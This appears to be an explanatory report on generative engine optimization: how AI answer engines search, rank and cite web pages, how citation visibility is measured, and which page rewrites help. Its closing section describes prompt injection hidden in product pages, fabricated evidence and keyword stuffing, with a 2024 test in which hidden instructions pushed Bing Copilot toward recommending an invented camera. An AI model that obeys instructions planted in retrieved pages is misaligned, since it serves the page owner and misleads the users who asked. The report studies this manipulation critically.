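# Gaming AI search answers, and whether access to model internals helps

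## How an answer engine finds, ranks and cites sources

An answer engine is a search system in which a language model reads web pages and writes one answer, usually with links to some of those pages as citations. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Examples of answer engines include ChatGPT search, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read, whereas users of an answer engine mostly see a shop's or newspaper's content as the model presents it. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of changing content so that answer engines cite, use or recommend it more. A 2023 paper coined the term, and companies such as Profound and AirOps now sell GEO as a service.

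*Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of American adults reported using AI to find information at least some of the time. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports Google's claim that its AI search features send billions of clicks to the web every week.

In an example from Wen and colleagues, a user asks an answer engine, "What is the best office chair?" The user wants neutral advice, and the platform wants to give a helpful answer. A retailer called ErgoChair wants sales and has hired a GEO firm to get its chairs into the answer. The platform goes through several stages between receiving the question and linking to ErgoChair's page, and the retailer has much more influence over some stages than others.

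### One question, from search to citation

The engine may not search the web at all. ChatGPT searches automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and users can also turn search on themselves. Without a search, the model answers from what it learned in training, so nothing ErgoChair changes on its site this week can affect the answer. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites an audit by Schulte and colleagues in which 57.8% of ChatGPT runs involved no web search, though the audit used a small set of Swiss queries. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that accompany ordinary results, also appear only for some queries. Xu and colleagues, cited in the same survey, found them on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries but on 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions.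 The retailer controls neither how users phrase their queries nor when the operator's system searches or shows a summary. To an outsider, citations are good evidence that the engine searched, but their absence is weaker evidence that it didn't, because OpenAI says only that answers based on a search "may" include them.

When the engine does search, it seldom uses the user's own words. ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to search partners, and may send narrower queries after seeing the first results. It can draw on saved memories and approximate location when rewriting. In OpenAI's example, if a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Similarly, if someone who once mentioned back pain asks the chair question, it could search for lumbar support. In Google's version,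 called query fan-out, the model generates several related queries at once. A question about a weedy lawn might produce one search for herbicides and another for removing weeds without chemicals.

In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT rewrites users' questions into search queries. They captured the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser, which included many of the queries run and the pages retrieved. Between March and July 2026 they put 80 questions to the fast "Instant" settings of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, 20 times each. ChatGPT never searched for the user's exact words in the runs whose queries they could observe. For questions asked in Chinese, more than two thirds of the runs searched only in English. A slower GPT-5.4 "Thinking" setting, tested on 30 questions, averaged 11.8 queries per run over about three rounds, and more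 than half the queries in the later rounds restricted the search to a named site. A retailer who monitors results for "best office chair" may therefore be watching a query that ChatGPT never sent. The retailer can only guess at the real queries and publish pages that answer them.

Each query goes to a retriever, the component that picks candidate pages from an index built by crawlers. Wen and colleagues describe the usual method as a quick keyword match followed by a comparison of meaning, in which the system converts the query and each page into lists of numbers and scores how closely they align. Site owners have the most direct influence at this stage, starting with whether they make their pages accessible. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, and its site must be included in AI features in Search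 Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. OpenAI asks sites to admit its crawler but doesn't guarantee placement. ChatGPT also draws on other companies' indexes, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* lists Bing as a recipient of search queries, which are sent without account details. Pages by reviewers, forum users and rival shops can also be candidates, which is why GEO firms, as Wen and colleagues describe them, also spread their clients' material across outside platforms such as Reddit.

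The candidate pages vary between runs of the same question. Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 main candidate pages per run on average with GPT-5.5 Instant. When they also counted the supporting pages attached to references, they found an average of 132 different pages across twenty runs of the same question, and 44.5% of those pages appeared in only one run.

A reranker may then reorder the candidates, and only the top few enter the context, the text the language model reads when it answers. If the context holds five pages, the page in sixth place contributes nothing. Wen and colleagues stress that a slight change in a page's score can therefore move it into or out of the context and change the evidence behind the answer. They gave seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 questions, each paired with a paraphrase, and the domains the Gemini models cited changed between question and paraphrase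 in every pair. The test was small, and some of the change may be ordinary variation, since repeating a question word for word also draws different pages. The test also cannot show which stage caused the change. Reranking is the hardest stage to observe from outside. Martinez notes that content creators generally cannot see the full candidate set, the reranking scores or the internal states of the model that writes the answer.

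Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Jiang and colleagues counted 6.5 cited pages on average, including supporting pages that the user may not see listed separately. Cited pages tended to have longer excerpts, with 16.9% of their excerpts running to at least 500 characters, compared with 1.9% for uncited pages. The type of site or its position in the results could explain this correlation. At this stage, a page's wording directly influences the model, and most published experiments start here, whether they test honest rewriting or attacks. A citation also differs from a recommendation. The answer might link to ErgoChair for a price but recommend a rival's chair, or recommend ErgoChair based on a magazine review and link only to the magazine.

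Anyone can see the finished answer and its links. What else a site owner can learn depends on the operator:

- Microsoft reports the "grounding queries" behind a site's citations, which Practical Ecommerce's *Bing's Improved AI Performance Section* explains as the key phrases the AI used to retrieve the cited content. Microsoft's *New AI Visibility Insights in Bing Webmaster Tools* adds Citation Share, a site's percentage of all citations for a given query, but withholds the names of the competitors who received the rest. The data are a sample and not a full log, as Search Engine Journal pointed out of an earlier version of the dashboard.
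- Google has reported clicks from AI features, alongside impressions, since 1 December 2026. It also shows how often answers on a topic linked to the site. It groups queries into topics and, citing privacy, does not reveal individual ones, Schwartz reports.
- OpenAI shares ChatGPT metrics only with publishers that have licensed content to it, according to Practical Ecommerce.

Neither Microsoft nor Google describes any figure for pages that the engine retrieved but did not cite. A retailer with no citations therefore cannot tell from these reports whether the engine failed to retrieve its page or retrieved it without citing it.

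### The arithmetic of a citation

Martinez ties the stages together in a short identity:

P(cited) = P(search is used) × P(page retrieved, given search) × P(page cited, given retrieval)

It follows from the rules of probability, as long as the engine cites only pages it has retrieved. Reranking has no separate term. If "retrieved" means the wide list of candidates, the last factor includes the chance that a page passes reranking and enters the context. If it means only the pages that reached the context, the middle factor includes that chance.

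Suppose the engine runs a search for 40% of requests for the best office chair, the retriever finds ErgoChair's page in 20% of those searches, and the model cites the page 50% of the time when it is retrieved. Then P(cited) = 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04, or 4 answers in 100.

Three different figures could correctly describe this page. An experimenter who placed it in the context by hand would report 50%. A dashboard that excluded answers written without a search would show 10%. The rate users encounter is 4%. To interpret a success rate from a GEO firm or a paper on attacks, readers first need to know which of the factors the test held at 1.

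A change that raises one factor can also lower another enough to reduce P(cited). Suppose the GEO firm rewrites the page, and the model now cites it 75% of the time after retrieval. If the other factors stay the same, P(cited) rises to 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.06. But if the new text matches the engine's queries less well and retrieval falls from 0.2 to 0.12, P(cited) is 0.036, lower than the 0.04 before the rewrite. A test with the page already in context would still show a 50% gain.

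### Three kinds of access

Papers on influencing answer engines usually describe the access they assume as black-box or white-box. An experimenter with black-box access sees only what a system returns for a given input, while one with white-box access can read the model's weights, gradients and internal activations. These labels are too coarse, because "black-box" covers both querying a commercial product and running unlimited trials on a model the experimenter runs locally.

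Someone who queries the live engine tests all its stages at once, along with the noise in each. Each question takes time or money, the index changes from day to day, and the operator can switch models without notice. Two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions dropped to a fallback model after 14 and 16 successful runs. There is also no convenient substitute for the live engine. When the same researchers pooled five pages of Google results with the sources returned by OpenAI's paid API, they recovered only 28.3% of the web addresses that ChatGPT's website cited under GPT-5.3, and 26.2% under GPT-5.5. They recovered about half of the cited sites.

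The alternative is to study an open model, whose developer has published the weights for download, in place of the closed engine. A model used this way is called a surrogate model. The researcher pays only for computing, decides exactly which pages are in the context, and can repeat a trial with one sentence changed. If the researcher looks only at the outputs, this is still black-box work, but it is much easier than testing a live engine. The literature does not clearly separate these settings. In a comparison table, Wen and colleagues class both Pfrommer and colleagues (2024) and Nestaas and colleagues (2024) as black-box, although Pfrommer and colleagues report evaluating on a fixed offline dataset and Nestaas and colleagues report querying deployed engines about pages on their own site.

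Anyone running an open model can also inspect its internal calculations. A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a very long series of arithmetic operations. The weights are the fixed numbers used in those operations, often billions of them. Activations are the intermediate results for one particular text. Editing a sentence on the chair page changes the activations but not the weights.

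A gradient is a list of slopes, each showing how quickly one output, such as the probability that the answer names ErgoChair first, would change as one number going into the calculation increased very slightly. If the output were 3a − 2b, the gradient would be (3, −2), meaning that raising a increases the output and raising b decreases it. An experimenter without the gradient has to try one change after another and compare the answers, whereas a single gradient calculation estimates the effect of every small change at once. The estimate holds only close to the starting point, and text can only change by whole words, so a predicted gain can vanish when the text actually changes. Gradients are mainly useful for finding text that has a chosen effect, and activations for explaining why a text has the effect it does.

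OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of the models behind ChatGPT search and AI Mode, so outsiders can do this kind of work only on a surrogate. Its value against the real engine depends on transfer, the degree to which text tuned on one model also works on another. Measuring transfer requires testing the original page as well, because the tuned page's results alone would be misleading. For example, if tuning raises the number of trials in which ErgoChair ranks first from 10 to 80 out of 100 on the surrogate, and from 15 to 20 out of 100 on the live engine, the gain is 70 percentage points on the surrogate but only 5 on the live engine.

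Transfer between language models also concerns only the last factor of the identity. A surrogate that writes answers does not reproduce the engine's search trigger, query rewriter or index, and even text that transfers perfectly has no effect if the retriever never returns the page it is on. The engine's operator can read its own model's activations and gradients and inspect its own candidate lists, so it needs no surrogate and loses nothing in transfer. White-box methods could therefore work well for a defender even where they do little for an outside attacker.

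### Where optimization ends and manipulation begins

Honest rewriting and attacks both work through the text of a page, and often have the same goal. Martinez therefore distinguishes them by the limits the writer accepts, and proposes four tests. The facts and their qualifications must remain true. Statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. The document must inform its reader and contain no hidden commands to the model. It must also disclose any commercial interest and not disparage competitors with invented claims. A page that fails any one of these tests is manipulation, meaning influence by false evidence, hidden instructions or concealed interest.

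ErgoChair passes if, under its own name, it puts the seat dimensions first on its product page and links to a genuine laboratory report on how much weight the chair bears. It fails if it publishes testimonials from invented customers, even if the testimonials are fluent and relevant.

Martinez's fourth test, disclosure, rules out some content that Wen and colleagues' distinction between benign and malicious actors would allow. Their distinction rests on truthfulness and verifiability, and their examples of malice are fabricated statistics, fake endorsements and injected instructions. An accurate, well-sourced forum post that ErgoChair paid for and did not label would count as benign by that standard, but it fails the disclosure test. Wen and colleagues do worry about such posts, but they treat undisclosed commercial influence as a separate risk.

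A harder case is a retailer that writes a separate page for every query the engine might generate, with hundreds of variants such as chairs for tall people, chairs for small flats and chairs for long shifts. Every page could be true, properly sourced, free of instructions and openly signed, and so pass all four of Martinez's tests. Google still counts the practice as spam when its main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. An outsider has to infer that purpose, whereas Martinez's tests mostly depend on things an auditor can check one page at a time. None of them measures the number of pages, which is the objection in this case.

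## Measuring visibility, and what honest rewriting changes

Suppose ErgoChair's GEO firm rewrites the retailer's product page and reports that the page's "AI visibility" has risen by 40%. The figure might describe how often answers cite the page, how much of their text draws on it, or how many shoppers click through to the shop. The rise might also be luck, because an answer engine can cite different pages each time someone asks the same question.

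### What the common measures count

The citation rate is the share of runs in which the answer cites a given page. It is easy to understand, but it depends on choices that can't always be seen from a headline figure. One firm may count a citation of any page on ErgoChair's site, while another counts only the product page. A firm may also leave out answers that had no sources, which raises the rate.

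In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), who run a company that sells such measurements, show that the rule for counting a website as visible can more than triple the result. They followed 5,950 pairs of a query and a website in Google's AI Overviews. In a single round of data collection, the website appeared among the sources for 19.3% of the pairs on average. Over 11 to 13 rounds, it appeared at least once for 71.7% of them. A dashboard that marks a site as visible after one appearance would report the higher number, which can only grow with more rounds.

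The score also depends on which questions are asked. Martinez describes Sharma's study of 112 startups, in which ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of the products when the question named them but mentioned them in only 3.32% of answers to general questions. A firm could therefore raise ErgoChair's score by adding questions that contain its name.

Even a carefully defined citation rate doesn't measure how the page is used in the answer, including whether the answer recommends the product. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of how the lists in AI answers vary, found that answers with the same sources, and even the same search query, listed different items. The rate also doesn't show whether a citation supports its sentence. Martinez cites a 2023 audit of four early engines in which only 74.5% of citations did.

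Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, the paper that coined the term, proposed position-adjusted word count to capture how much of an answer each source receives. For every sentence that cites a source, they count the words and multiply by a weight that shrinks the later the sentence comes:

score = sum of (words in sentence × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ total words in the answer

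If a sentence cites several sources, each source gets an equal share of the words. The scores are then scaled so that they add up to 100 across all the sources in an answer.

Suppose an answer has two sentences of 20 words each, the first citing ErgoChair and the second a magazine. By plain word count, each source scores 50 out of 100. The position weights are e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61 for the first sentence and e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 for the second, so ErgoChair scores 62.2 and the magazine 37.8 after scaling to a total of 100. If the model swaps the two sentences without changing a word, the magazine's score rises from 37.8 to 62.2, a relative gain of 65%.

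The weights assume that people read early sentences more than late ones. Aggarwal and colleagues based this on click rates in ordinary search results and did not test it on readers of AI answers. The score also ignores tone, so 20 words warning shoppers off ErgoChair count as much as 20 words of praise. And it combines whether a page is cited with how much space it gets once cited. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* because 43% of the relevant pages in their experiments received no citation, and for those pages the amount of space is irrelevant.

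Martinez credits Zhang and colleagues with the newer term "absorption", which means how much a source contributes to an answer's facts, wording or structure. By their measure, ChatGPT cites fewer sources than Google or Perplexity but draws more on each. Their published score combines a source's position, repetition and coverage with the similarity between its text and the answer's. But similarity is weak evidence that the model used a source. If ErgoChair and the magazine both give the same seat height, the answer will resemble both pages whichever one the model relied on. Martinez suggests a better test, generating the answer with and without the source and comparing the facts that change. Outsiders can do that with a model they run themselves, but they can't remove a page from ChatGPT's context.

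### How much answers change on their own

Researchers usually compare the sources of two runs using Jaccard similarity, the number of sources the two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. Two lists of ten with five in common have 15 distinct sources in total, so their similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

Several groups have applied this measure to repeated questions. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (*Don't Measure Once*, 2026) put 32 German-language questions to four engines from Swiss servers. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 2026) ran each of 100 queries twice at the same time and included Google's ordinary results for comparison. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, 2025) waited about two months between runs. Mehri and colleagues asked ChatGPT 100 questions, three times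 on each of 12 occasions.

| System | Time between runs | Jaccard similarity | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, ordinary results | None | 0.78 | Grossman and colleagues |
| AI Overviews | None | 0.66 | Grossman and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | None | 0.46 | Grossman and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | Same occasion | 0.30 | Mehri and colleagues |
| Gemini | Up to 24 hours | 0.51 | Schulte and colleagues |
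| Google AI Mode | Up to 24 hours | 0.32 | Schulte and colleagues |
| Perplexity | Up to 24 hours | 0.28 | Schulte and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | Up to 24 hours | 0.23 | Schulte and colleagues |
| Google, ordinary results | Two months | 0.45 | Kirsten and colleagues |
| AI Overviews | Two months | 0.18 | Kirsten and colleagues |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the rows come from different questions and because Mehri and colleagues compared whole sites while Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages. But Google's ordinary results were the most stable in each study that included them.

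Most of the change happens from one run to the next, and waiting a day adds little. Schulte and colleagues found average similarities of 0.34 to 0.42 between consecutive days, depending on the topic, and 0.32 to 0.43 between runs within 24 hours. In the ChatGPT data of Mehri and colleagues, similarity fell only from 0.30 within an occasion to 0.28 across days. Two lists of equal length with a similarity of 0.35 share about half their entries, so Schulte and colleagues overstate the turnover when they interpret that score as 65% of sources changing overnight.

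A source that disappears from one answer may therefore still be among those the engine uses. In another set of AI Overviews, Mehri and colleagues found that 45.7% of sites dropped out between one round and the next. After modelling the randomness of single answers, they estimated that only about 4.5% had left the set of sources Google used for the query. The estimate depends on their model, which they had not finished checking, but the gap is large enough to make a single "lost citation" alert nearly worthless.

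Trivial changes in wording make the sources vary more. Grossman and colleagues altered 200 queries in ways that kept the meaning, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark. They compared the sources by rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 like Jaccard similarity but gives more weight to the top of the list. For AI Overviews, the overlap fell from 0.69 when they repeated a query to 0.49 when they reworded it. For ordinary results, it fell from 0.86 to 0.74. Gemini's overlap barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.50, because its sources already varied so much between identical queries.

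The substance of the answer can also change. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that call for a yes, a no or a mixed answer, and repeated them five minutes later. Although they set the models' randomness to zero wherever the operator allowed it, between 9% and 27% of the answers switched category, depending on the engine. In one AI Overview, the answer to whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre changed from no to yes.

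ChatGPT also often gives no sources. In same-day runs by Schulte and colleagues, 57.8% of its answers had no citations. They inferred that ChatGPT had not searched in those runs, but it may have searched in some of them without citing anything.

### Why a few runs cannot establish a modest gain

Suppose the true citation rate of ErgoChair's page for one question is 30%, and a rewrite raises it to 40%. The firm asks the question eight times before the change and eight times after. Treating the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

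√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 8 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.24

or 24 percentage points, more than twice the gain the firm hopes to detect. A useless rewrite would often look good, too. If the rate stayed at 30%, there would still be about one chance in five that the second set of eight runs contained at least two more citations than the first, an apparent gain of 25 points or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting the real 10-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need about 350 runs of each version.

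Failing to find a citation is equally weak evidence. Mehri and colleagues calculate that a page with no citations in three runs could still have a true citation rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per question for tracking a brand and eight for tracking sources, but they chose those numbers to bring the standard error of a single rate below 10 percentage points, and comparing two rates takes many more runs. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sampled three engines repeatedly on three consumer topics and found that many apparent differences between sites were within measurement noise.

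Running one question 350 times would settle the matter only for that question. Runs on the same day also share an index and a model version, so they're less informative than the formula assumes. *Ask Again* recommends testing many questions, each before and after the change. This design also needs a comparison with pages nobody rewrote, since the engine may have changed between the two measurements.

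### The experiment behind the "40%" claim

Much of the marketing around GEO goes back to a 2023 experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues. They assembled GEO-bench, a set of 10,000 queries from sources such as Bing and Google search logs, debate topics and Reddit questions, and kept 1,000 for testing. For each query, they gave the text of the top five Google results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote five answers. They then chose one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it, and generated the answers again.

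They tried nine kinds of rewriting. Three added quotations, statistics or references to sources. One stuffed the page with keywords from the query. The other five changed the style, either by making the text more authoritative, simpler or more fluent, or by adding unusual words or technical terms.

Without rewriting, the chosen page had a position-adjusted word count of 19.3. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2, statistics to 25.2, fluent prose to 24.7 and references to 24.6. Keyword stuffing, an old search engine optimization trick, lowered it to 17.7. The "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract is the relative increase from 19.3 to 27.2, which is 41%.

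Five sources share 100 points, so an even share is 20, and the page began very close to that. The rewrite added 7.9 points, which came from the other four pages, whose average fell from 20.2 to 18.2. When Aggarwal and colleagues applied the same method to all five pages at once, no page could gain unless another lost. With added references, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% and the top-ranked page lost 30.3%.

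The page was in the context before and after the rewrite, so the experiment held the first two factors of the citation identity at 1 and did not measure retrieval. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the effect on search rankings, though they expected it to be small because their methods did not change links or domain names. They also tested the methods on Perplexity, where adding quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1. But according to Martinez, they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them on the web.

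The figure also does not measure traffic, because the experiment had no users. A larger share of the words may not bring proportionally more visitors, and few readers click on citations. Tian and colleagues cite an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of the users who saw an AI summary clicked a source in it. When there was no summary, 15% clicked an ordinary result.

The experiment did not require the added material to be true. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriting model added to a page about robots and jobs the claim that "robotic involvement" had risen 70% over a decade, without citing a source. The page's visibility rose by 65.5%. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from giving real evidence and how much from only appearing to. A retailer that copied this method without finding a real statistic would fail the tests of honest optimization.

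### What happened when others tested the same methods

In *Think Before Writing*, Liu and Xu (2026) tried the nine methods with three later models, which have since been superseded. Every method did worse than leaving the page alone. With GPT-4o-mini, the unmodified page scored 13.34 and the rewritten versions between 10.92 and 12.21. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores fell from 8.89 to between 4.62 and 5.62, and with Qwen-Plus, from 5.20 to between 2.75 and 3.72.

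Liu and Xu did not repeat the 2023 experiment exactly. They added a sixth page, written by a language model, to the five from Google. Polishing a page with one language model may help less if another has already polished it. They also compared the old methods with their own system, FeatGEO, which describes a page by 13 features, such as its length, headings and density of statistics. FeatGEO searches for good combinations of these features and has a model write a new page to match. They report that it increased visibility on all three engines. A language model judged the quality of the results, but this did not check whether the new page's facts were correct.

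*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting more broadly, using about 1,900 queries and 16,360 documents in six domains. Three domains involve recommending products (retail goods, video games and books), and three involve answering questions (from the web, the news and debates). The benchmark measured whether the model cited a page earlier after the rewrite. By Martinez's count, only 3 of 54 method-domain combinations had a statistically significant positive effect, and none of those was in question answering. Several methods moved pages down in the citation order.

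Some of the 51 of 54 combinations without a significant gain may still have had a small effect, because a strict correction for multiple tests makes small gains harder to detect. But Puerto and colleagues report average gains close to zero, and they found that moving a page higher in the context helped far more than rewriting it. The gains also shrank as more of the competing pages used a method, which makes sense when only one page can be cited first.

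The choice of measure explains part of the conflict with the 2023 result. A quotation gives the model more to write about a page but doesn't necessarily make it mention the page sooner, so word count can rise while citation order stays the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and Xu used a position-weighted word count and still found losses. The models, the competing pages and the original quality of the text also differed.

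Studies of online shopping have found similar results. Martinez summarizes E-GEO, a study by Bagga and colleagues in which 10 of 15 common rewriting rules had no effect or a negative one. Instructions that the researchers refined by systematic trial did better and had much in common across product types. Martinez also describes a controlled experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues with 252,000 trials on six models. Relevance to the question and position in the context most influenced which source the model cited first. Explicit prices and recent dates helped, while formatting alone did little. These results suggest that ErgoChair would benefit more from publishing the facts shoppers ask about than from restyling the ones already on the page.

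### How a better page can get fewer citations

Nearly all of these experiments guarantee the page a place in the model's context. But in SAGEO Arena, a test environment by Kim and colleagues that Martinez describes, a page must get through retrieval and reranking before the model can cite it. The environment has 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries.

Rewriting the body text made pages about 9% less likely to be among the top 20 retrieved and 16% less likely to be in the top 10 after reranking. Final citations fell by 6%. One likely reason is that retrievers compare the page with the query, and new material can weaken the match even when it makes the page more persuasive. The 2023 paper's expectation that such edits would hardly affect search rankings did not hold here.

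Citations fell less than top-10 places did, which suggests that the rewriting helped the pages that still reached the top 10. If the model cites only pages in the top 10, and the averages combine as simple proportions, it must have cited those pages about 12% more often than before (0.94 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.12). It would have had to cite them about 19% more often to offset the 16% drop in top-10 places (1 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.19).

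SAGEO Arena also found that changing a page's structural fields could improve retrieval without having the same effect on reranking or citation, so a gain at one stage is weak evidence of a gain at the next.

Tian and colleagues' system, AgentGEO, is designed to diagnose why a page goes uncited before changing it. They compared 949 uncited pages with cited competitors that the engine had retrieved for the same query, and had a language model diagnose each failure. In 65.5% of cases the page lacked the information needed to answer the query, as when a page on British tax deadlines was retrieved for a question about American taxes. In 23.6% the engine could not properly load the page or extract its text. Poor presentation accounted for only 5.4%, and the remaining 5.5% were due to factors outside the page, such as the engine favoring a better-known source. Human reviewers agreed with the model's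 labels in 84% of a sample of 100, but that doesn't prove that fixing the diagnosed problem would have got a page cited.

AgentGEO then makes a small repair, tests the page again and repeats if necessary. Tian and colleagues report 15–40% relative improvements in citation rate while changing about 5% of the text, whereas general rewriting methods change 25%. They evaluated the pages on queries that were not used during the repairs, which guards against tailoring a page to one phrasing. On some specialized topics, general rules made citation less likely while targeted repairs helped. But AgentGEO retests each page against the same competitors, so its repair loop does not check whether a change makes the page harder to retrieve. A repair that adds missing information is honest only if that information is true.

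### What citation records and traffic logs can show

The main weakness of the laboratory tests is that researchers place pages in the engine's context by hand. Records of real citations by commercial engines avoid this problem, but their weakness is that the pages' features were not assigned at random.

Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models*, analysed about two million citations by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews over six months, and about 10,000 of the cited pages. Their firm, Discovered Labs, collected the data while tracking visibility for 19 business software brands. Among page features, the strongest predictor of citations was the overlap between the page's words and the firm's list of questions about the brand. Pages with one standard deviation more overlap had roughly 30% more citations.

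That fits the laboratory finding that relevance matters most, but there are other possible explanations. The firm's analysts wrote the questions for each client and may have used the client's own vocabulary. The association was indeed considerably larger for clients' pages than for competitors' pages.

Many of the other features GEO consultants recommend lost their apparent effect when Moore and Dunne compared pages within the same site. Page speed is the clearest case. Across all sites, faster pages received fewer citations, because large brands tend to have both slow pages and many citations. Within a site, the relationship shrank to about zero or reversed. FAQ sections and short summaries had only small positive associations with citations. Only about 14% of the variation in citation counts was between pages of the same site, so most of it reflected differences between sites, which editing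 a page would not change.

Comparing pages within a site removes the influence of the brand, but other differences between pages remain. A company may put more effort into its most important pages, adding better information and more links as well as summaries. Moore and Dunne also included only pages with at least two citations, so their data cannot show how cited pages differ from uncited ones.

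Studying only cited pages can even create false patterns. Suppose an engine cites a page if it has either a famous publisher or an unusually clear answer. Nearly all the cited pages from obscure publishers would then have clear answers, so fame would appear to make answers less clear. Mehri and colleagues warn of a similar bias in lists of displayed sources, which depend on both what the engine read and how it wrote the answer. Collecting more data does not remove the bias.

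Jiang and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their traces of ChatGPT include uncited candidates. They found that ChatGPT was more likely to cite a page in a given run of a question if the page appeared more often among the candidates in other runs. For GPT-5.5 Instant, ranking pages by this frequency would place a cited page above an uncited one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For whole sites, the figure was 71%. The pattern could help ErgoChair predict which pages will be cited, but Jiang and colleagues caution that making a page turn up more often would not necessarily earn it more citations. A page may be both retrieved and cited often because it matches the question well.

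Visits are closer to what a retailer cares about. Martinez describes a study in which Watanabe and Nakayashiki analyzed the server logs of one website that had applied GEO to some of its pages. Visits from ChatGPT to the whole site grew 5.7-fold, but visits to the unchanged pages also grew 3.5-fold over the same period, as ChatGPT gained users. After allowing for that growth, the researchers estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.82, with a 95% interval from 1.31 to 2.54.

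They also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if the changes had happened at other times. The p-value was 0.16, so ordinary fluctuations could explain the difference. An industry study by Zhang and colleagues reports 20% more traffic than a control group after a large rollout, but Martinez notes that the study does not adequately describe the size of the groups or how the company assigned pages to them. Randomly choosing which pages to rewrite would give a clearer answer, provided the rewritten pages did not take visits from other pages on the same site.

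## Text that sways the model after a page is retrieved

Manipulative text can help a page a great deal once the model has it in context, whereas honest rewriting rarely does. Since 2024, several research groups have changed which product a model recommended or which document it ranked first by adding text to a page, without access to the model's weights. Most of them gave the page to the model directly, so their success rates describe only the last factor of the citation identity, which covers what happens after the engine retrieves the page.

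### Commands, claims and imitation

ErgoChair's GEO firm could use text that shoppers can't see to instruct the model to recommend ErgoChair. This is prompt injection, which means putting instructions in content that the model should treat as data. If it works, the model follows ErgoChair's instructions instead of doing what the shopper asked.

Fabricated evidence can sway a model without changing its task. The page might report that a laboratory rated ErgoChair above its rivals when no such test took place. A model that accepts the claim can follow the shopper's request and still recommend the wrong chair. A filter that looks for commands would miss the claim because it contains none.

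A page can also appear relevant to a query it doesn't answer, for example by repeating the query's words. This keyword stuffing mainly targets retrievers and rerankers.

Manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing here. Models tend to favor text that closely matches the user's request, so a shop that describes its phones as the best and cheapest may gain when users ask for that. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) point out that conventional search optimization encourages such matching. They add that policing it might require someone to judge whether the claim is true, which Martinez's tests of honest optimization do require.

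### Why a model can mistake a page for an instruction

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved pages as one sequence of text, usually with markers between them. The model learns during training what the markers mean, but nothing forces it to treat the text after a "document" marker only as information. Developers also train models to follow instructions. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* that this training may make a model respond to anything that looks like a user's instruction, wherever it appears.

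In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) distinguish two failures. In boundary confusion, the model does not separate a document's content from instructions inserted into it. In priority confusion, the model stops applying its original criteria when given a conflicting instruction. Clearer boundary markers might fix boundary confusion, but they wouldn't help a model that still gives the page's instruction priority. Qian and colleagues infer both failures from the models' choices, so the terms describe behavior, not a known internal cause.

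Even a model that never mistook page text for instructions could be misled by fabricated evidence. An answer engine is supposed to use the information about chairs on the pages it retrieves, and a false statement about a chair has the same form as a true one.

### Tests on Bing and Perplexity in 2024

Nestaas and colleagues ran the best-known tests on commercial engines, with only black-box access. They filled 50 pages of their own website with invented cameras, books and news outlets, and hid instructions on some of the pages. They told the affected companies about the problem in March 2024, posted the paper that June and presented it at a machine learning conference in 2025.

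In the main test, Microsoft's Bing Copilot chose between the invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Without an attack, it recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time. With hidden instructions on the camera's page, the rate rose to 59.4%, just above the 57.9% for real cameras. An answer could recommend several products, so the rates need not add up to 100%. The gain of 25 percentage points matters more than the lead over the real brands, which is too small to mean much.

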